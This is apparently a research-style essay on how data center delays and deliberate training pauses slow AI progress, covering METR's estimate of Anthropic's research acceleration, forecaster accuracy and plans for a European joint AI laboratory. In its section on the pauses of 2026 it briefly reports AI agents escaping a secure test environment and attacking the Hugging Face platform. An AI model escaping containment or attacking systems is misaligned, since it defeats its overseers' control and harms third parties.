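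Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which roughly follows the old trend until about 2028 and then falls below it. In their model, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

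The delays get longer if each increase in compute improves AI less than the last, and the levelling off in the paper's data is weak evidence that this happens. In that case, AI that can do week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two. But the model assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", some researchers' term for AI systems improving their own methods faster and faster without more chips. If AI labour can substitute for compute in research, the delays will be shorter.

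### Late sites and record sites

Many data centers opened late or not at all in 2026, so the year is a partial test of how much such delays slow AI progress. By most signs, compute kept growing. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data center by computing capacity, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Date of record | Site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 |
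| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (SpaceX) | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |

The record for computing doubled about every seven months, while the record for electric power at one site doubled every ten months. The difference comes mainly from newer chips, which do more computing with the same electricity.

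Prometheus took the record even though it had not reached the gigawatt that Epoch AI had forecast for that month. Despite this delay, the record rose more than ninefold in less than two years.

No single site holds much of the world's compute. Late in 2025, the 13 large American sites that Epoch AI was tracking together had about 15% of the chips delivered in recent years. A delay at one of them therefore has little effect on the industry as a whole, even if it sets the tenant back a lot.

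### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data.

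The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of test results. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

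*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI helping with research. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires the speed-up to be plausibly due to AI and not to compute.

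Others give AI less of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

and finds that the growth in research compute reduces AI's share to less than half. If labour and compute grew in step, for example, labour would supply 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

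The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a late site slows research. A team with the same labour but 2.2 times less research compute than it planned would work at about 70% of the planned speed. That is a serious slowdown, though much smaller than if research speed depended on compute alone. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a chip shortage would reduce labour as well as experiments.

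*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread by a pseudonymous writer, suggests that the acceleration may have little to do with AI assistance. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025. This looks similar, so it may be the same one-time gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later. That would fit METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with the 80% estimate for the current speed-up, but the question is still open because most of the internal evidence is redacted.

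Under any of these explanations, Anthropic is a poor test of what happens to a developer without enough chips, because it was among the developers best supplied with new data centers while it sped up. Its main site at New Carlisle grew from 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025 to 690,000 in March 2026, and it also rented Colossus 1.

If METR is right about the pace of progress, however, delays now set developers back by less time than they used to. A 2.2-fold shortfall in compute equals 3.4 months of progress at the older rates, but 1.7 months at twice the pace. This assumes that scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and that the faster research does not depend on the missing chips.

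### Forecasters who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, Todd had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

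AI progress came sooner than nearly everyone predicted, but later than company leaders expected. Todd estimates that what leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Treated as schedules, their predictions slipped by up to 200%, which is more than ITER has slipped since its founding treaty.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median answers in one survey were close on most tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The errors that Todd describes seem to have grown in 2026, when progress was faster and the forecasts were made further in advance.

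Both sets of results compare progress with what people expected. To measure how much construction delays slowed progress, researchers would have to compare actual progress with what developers would have achieved if their data centers had opened on time, and nobody has observed that.

### How large an effect to expect

A rough calculation shows that the effect could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a developer starts the year with 100 units of compute and plans to end it with 220. If a quarter of the 120 new units are late, in line with the better evidence on how many serious projects miss their dates, it ends the year with 190. At a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, its compute is about 2.2 months behind plan. If between 40% and 100% of that delay carries over to its models, they are roughly one to two months behind.

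A loss of two months would not show up in METR's data, because estimates of Anthropic's pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. If the same share of new capacity were late every year, last year's late buildings would open while this year's fell behind, so the developer would stay about two months behind its plan but grow at the same rate. Therefore, if the delays were mostly a few months long, one would expect rapid progress in 2026 whether the pass-through was high or low.

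Delays also take time to affect the models. The models of 2026 were trained mainly in data centers begun in 2024 or 2025. Even on schedule, Oracle's New Mexico campus would not have been used for any of them. If SemiAnalysis is right that the campus will get its first power in 2029, the delay will set back models that OpenAI had hoped to train in 2027 and 2028.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected a gap between record-setting sites in the same period. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July and no site to beat it until one of Google's reached 2 million in October 2027. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would more than quadruple over those 15 months. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since Epoch AI's database covered only about 44% of the world's AI compute in September. But if Google's site and all the others due to overtake Colossus 2 by January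 2028 slip by six months, Colossus 2's record could stand until spring 2028.

Developers will probably have fewer ways to make up for a late data center once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of their spending on compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, calculates that time horizons had been growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning reaches that point. After that, another tenfold increase in this kind of training will have to wait for new data centers.

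## What this implies for a joint international AI program

A company whose new data center is late can usually keep training on the chips it already has. A new program run by several governments would begin with no chips and no older model to improve, so a delay to its first cluster would delay its first model by the same amount. How much construction delays would slow the program therefore depends mostly on where it gets that first cluster.

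### A plan to build

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published an unusually detailed two-part plan for a joint international AI program. The first part, *CERN for AI* (2024), proposes that European countries buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips and install them on at most five campuses, so that a public laboratory could compete with the leading companies by 2026. The budget is €31.5 billion over three years, including €13 billion for chips, €5 billion for the network connecting them and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment.

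Each superchip combines two AI processors, so the plan amounts to 400,000 chips, the number that OpenAI's Abilene campus has room for. Abilene's last buildings came into use in autumn 2026, so the plan's estimate of what a competitive laboratory would need by 2026 was about right. Its estimate of power was probably too low, since it allows 470 megawatts for the chips, compared with 824 megawatts for those at Abilene. At the plan's price of €14 million per megawatt, Abilene's figure would raise the cost of buildings and equipment from €6.5 billion to about €11.5 billion.

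The second part, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, followed in early 2025 and describes how the laboratory would work. Each research program would have three months to refine its plan and then run for five to seven years. The laboratory would need €30–35 billion for its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers, and long-term commitments from its members after that. AI chips last about four years on average, so a seven-year research program would outlast its first set. The blueprint gives no dates for construction.

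The laboratory would own its computers. The 2024 report says the laboratory could instead rent chips from foreign cloud companies, but describes this as risky because Europe would depend on suppliers it does not control. The report calls the laboratory essentially "an infrastructure project" and recommends that someone from a large technology company run the building work. This design puts data center construction on the critical path from the start.

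### How quickly governments can found a laboratory

Some of the clearest warnings about delay come from the plan's supporters. Reddel and Pataki write in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that late infrastructure is a chronic problem in the EU, from energy and transport to cloud computing. The blueprint also treats the founding of the original CERN as an example to avoid. A physicist proposed a European laboratory in 1949, but the treaty that created CERN took effect only in 1954. The Centre for Future Generations thinks AI moves too fast for another treaty organisation.

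The blueprint holds, however, that a public program can move quickly. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU body that can combine money from the EU, governments and companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's public supercomputers, began operating 10 months after the European Commission proposed it. The blueprint also praises Britain's AI Safety Institute as a start-up within government that overcame bureaucratic obstacles quickly.

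EuroHPC is a good reply to the comparison with CERN's treaty, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly a joint program could get computers running. Its first supercomputer, Vega in Slovenia, opened in April 2021, more than three years after the Commission's proposal. The blueprint itself mentions two other warnings. SPRIN-D, a German agency for high-risk research, opened in 2019 but remained under its original bureaucratic constraints until Germany passed a law to free it in December 2023. And EuroHPC hired only 21 people in 2023, which brought its staff to 36, while the plan for the AI laboratory assumes a staff of 3,000.

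The comparison with ITER is weaker, at least if the members divide the work sensibly. One misshapen wedge can hold up all of ITER, but the think tank's plan would give each campus a complete cluster. In 2024 the think tank estimated that a single campus of 40,000 superchips could train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing. If five campuses each had an independent, even chance of opening on time, there would be a 97% chance that at least one opened on time and a 3% chance that all five did. The program would therefore benefit from dividing the work this way only if it could start at the first campus to open.

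Governments may still prefer a less efficient arrangement. The 2024 report warns that members will want to spread the chips across every participating country, which would slow training. The 2025 blueprint adds that members might favour projects that help their own industries. A program with 27 small sites would have many chances to open one on time, but no single site could train a frontier model.

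### Building a site or taking over a cluster

Permits could take longer than construction. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI data centres in Europe* reports that permits for a data center take more than 24 months in most EU countries and often more than 48. The table combines the 24-month figure with EuroHPC's 10 months, the one to two years it normally takes to build a large data center, and a six-month pretraining run. It assumes each step starts when the one before it ends.

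| Step | Own site | Existing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Founding the organisation | 10 months | 10 months |
| Permits | 24 months | – |
| Construction | 12–24 months | – |
| First pretraining run | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 52–64 months | 16 months |

The second column leaves out the time needed to negotiate a lease. Both columns leave out the time needed for preparation and hiring. A program could do this work while it waited for a building, but would have to rush it if it took over an existing cluster.

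If the Commission had proposed the laboratory in January 2025, the first pretrained model would have been finished between spring 2029 and spring 2030 on this schedule. The three-year budget would have run out before then, even if it began only when the organisation opened. These dates assume that every step takes as long as planned. If permits and construction ran 25% late, like the buildings at Abilene, the own-site design would take 9 to 12 months longer. If they ran 64% late, the average for nuclear plants, it would take 23 to 31 months longer.

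A joint program that takes over an existing cluster avoids construction delays for its first model. The model could still be late if negotiations drag on or staff are hard to hire, but the record of dams and reactors has little bearing on those delays.

Faster permits would help the builders more than faster construction. The Centre for Future Generations proposes special zones where authorities would have 180 days to decide, after which the project would be approved automatically. Spain tried a similar rule for energy projects, and by one estimate it halved permit times. With a 180-day limit, the total time to build on the program's own site would fall to between 34 and 46 months. A program could save more time by choosing land that already has permits and power, or by letting the host countries apply for permits while lawyers set up the organisation.

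Taking over a cluster raises a different problem for Europe, which has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, compared with almost 75% in the United States. A program of European states would probably have to rent compute abroad and accept the dependence that the think tank wants to avoid. A program that included the United States could use clusters on its members' territory, so the choice of members matters almost as much as the program's design.

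The price of renting is less of an obstacle. At the rates in five-year contracts in October 2026, renting a site with Abilene's 824 megawatts would cost roughly $8 billion to $15 billion a year. Three years' rent would total $24 billion to $46 billion, which ranges from about the cost of the plan's data centers to well above it, and the program would own nothing at the end.

Renting a cluster would not protect the program from construction delays for long. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months, so a cluster that matched the largest in the world when the program took it over would have less than a third of the largest one's capacity a year later. To keep up, the program would need a newly built cluster, and it would then face the same construction delays as other developers. By then it would have a trained model and experienced staff, so a delay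 would do less damage than at the start.

The joint laboratory that seven European countries launched in December 2026 is closer to this second design because it pools existing public computing capacity, so its planned start in the second quarter of 2027 is plausible. But at those rates, €1 billion would rent a site like Abilene for only about four to seven weeks, far less than the six months a flagship run takes.

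### BLOOM, JUPITER and the gigafactories

Europe's own projects show the same division between training and getting a computer to train on.

| Project | Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Training run | 18 weeks | about 17 weeks |
| BLOOM | End of the collaboration, release of the model | May 2022 | July 2022 |
| JUPITER | Start of operation | 2024 | September 2025 |
| AI gigafactories | Official call for bids | end of 2025 | summer 2026 |
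| AI gigafactories | Choice of winners | early 2027 | – |
| OpenEuroLLM | End of project | early 2028 | – |

The BLOOM model is the nearest thing to a finished joint program. More than a thousand researchers from many countries worked on it in BigScience, a collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face coordinated. They planned a one-year workshop from May 2021 and trained the model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. France gave them exclusive use of part of the supercomputer for 18 weeks, and training took about 17. Chips failed once or twice a week, but the team had spare machines ready.

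The BLOOM project finished about two months late, but its training run finished on time. One run on 384 chips is weak evidence about runs on 100,000, where something fails two or three times an hour. Still, an international team with no common employer was able to keep to its training schedule because the computer already existed. BLOOM was also slow compared with OpenAI, which had introduced GPT-3, a model of about the same size, two years earlier.

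JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is Europe's first exascale supercomputer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. EuroHPC signed the contract in October 2023 and expected the machine to start in 2024. Germany's chancellor inaugurated it in September 2025. If the plan meant the end of 2024, a 15-month project took 23 months, a slip of about 53%. The builders used prefabricated containers instead of an ordinary building, but this modular design did not keep the project on time either.

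The AI gigafactories are much larger than the existing AI factories. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* explains that the AI factories are upgrades to EuroHPC's supercomputing centres and mainly support research, while the gigafactories are meant for developing and training large models. The EU has committed €10 billion and hopes for €20 billion from private investors. An informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to The Good Lobby, an advocacy group. The official call closed to bidders on November 12, 2026. The EU is expected to choose the winners in early 2027, and construction could start the same year.

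All of the delay so far is in procurement. The Commission announced its plan for the gigafactories in early 2025, so about two years will have passed before construction starts. The call opened more than six months late, and during that delay the world's largest AI site roughly doubled its computing capacity. Newer chips could make up for part of the delay, unless the tender specifies exact chip models in advance.

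OpenEuroLLM, a group of some 20 European organisations developing open language models, uses time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, so it doesn't have to wait for a building. But it planned from the start to take three years, from February 2025, with a budget of €37.4 million. Even if it finishes on time, it could still be slow by the standards of companies that release a new model every two months.

### The pauses of 2026

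Developers also delay training on purpose. They did so several times in 2026, for reasons that have nothing to do with construction.

| Developer | What it held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks | To secure its research environments and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | no end date given | To gather more evidence of alignment first |
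| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | AI agents had escaped a secure test environment again |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, to January | To protect the model's weights and improve its alignment |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to help build stronger ones | 14 days per model | To take a first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement |

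The August entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company cited an attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The reason for the September pause comes from Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

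Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the company to postpone training its latest model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The 14-day wait is experimental and applies to models that advance the frontier (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers can use older models in the meantime. A developer that trained two such models a year would go without its best model for research for four weeks.

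### How a chosen pause differs from slip

Slip happens to a program against its managers' wishes, while a chosen pause is a decision. The two can look identical on a calendar, so it helps to separate them:

actual duration = baseline + chosen pauses + slip

Suppose a developer plans a six-month run, loses a month to faulty hardware and stops for two weeks to check the model's behaviour. The run takes seven and a half months, 25% longer than planned. The hardware fault accounts for 17 percentage points of that and the pause for 8. A forecaster could estimate the hardware delay from past runs, but the pause depends on what the developer finds in its models and how much risk it will accept. Records of reactor and railway projects don't contain that information.

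Managers can also include a pause in the baseline schedule. If a program always waits 14 days after training a frontier model, the planned wait slows the program but doesn't put it behind schedule.

A pause can overrun like any other task. Anthropic's postponement has a minimum length but no maximum, and Amodei said he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. If it lasted nine weeks instead of the minimum six, it would run 50% over. OpenAI gave no end date for its largest run, so there was no schedule against which to measure an overrun. When OpenAI announced that its two-week pause was over, many of its Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The improvements then proved inadequate and OpenAI had to stop again, much as a builder has to reopen a wall after a bad repair.

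Overruns are especially likely when a pause ends on a condition instead of a date. A two-week pause is easy to schedule, but a pause that lasts until the model is demonstrably safe depends on unfinished research, which could take far longer than anyone expects. A safety-minded program would probably choose the condition anyway, because ending the pause on time achieves little if the safety problem is still unsolved.

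Outsiders can find it hard to tell a pause from schedule slip, and companies have a reason to call a delay a safety measure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, and a reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on post-training. No public information settles the question. If the reader is right, the postponement is real but delays capability by much less than it delays pretraining, because the chips are doing other useful work. A developer could remove some of the doubt by publishing its schedule before a pause and reporting afterwards how it used its chips.

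### How slip uses up the time for a pause

Slip shortens the lead over rivals that would let a multinational program pause:

time available for a pause = lead − time lost to slip

A program that expects to be six months ahead could stop for six months without losing first place. If delays to its next data center set its models back by four months, it could stop for only two. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. A program that starts behind has no lead to use up, and its pause would slow the frontier only if the leaders stopped too.

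Expensive hardware also makes it tempting to continue. If the European laboratory's €13 billion of chips lasted four years, six idle weeks would waste about €375 million of their value. The laboratory could reduce the loss by using the chips for safety research or renting them out, which the Centre for Future Generations suggests for spare capacity.

A joint program would need clear rules for restarting as well as for stopping. The blueprint would leave daily decisions to the laboratory's managers and major strategic ones to a board of member states, with safety thresholds agreed in advance, but it does not specify who would end a pause. If the board had to approve each restart and met four times a year, a program ready to resume would wait an average of six or seven weeks for the next meeting, about as long as Anthropic's whole postponement.
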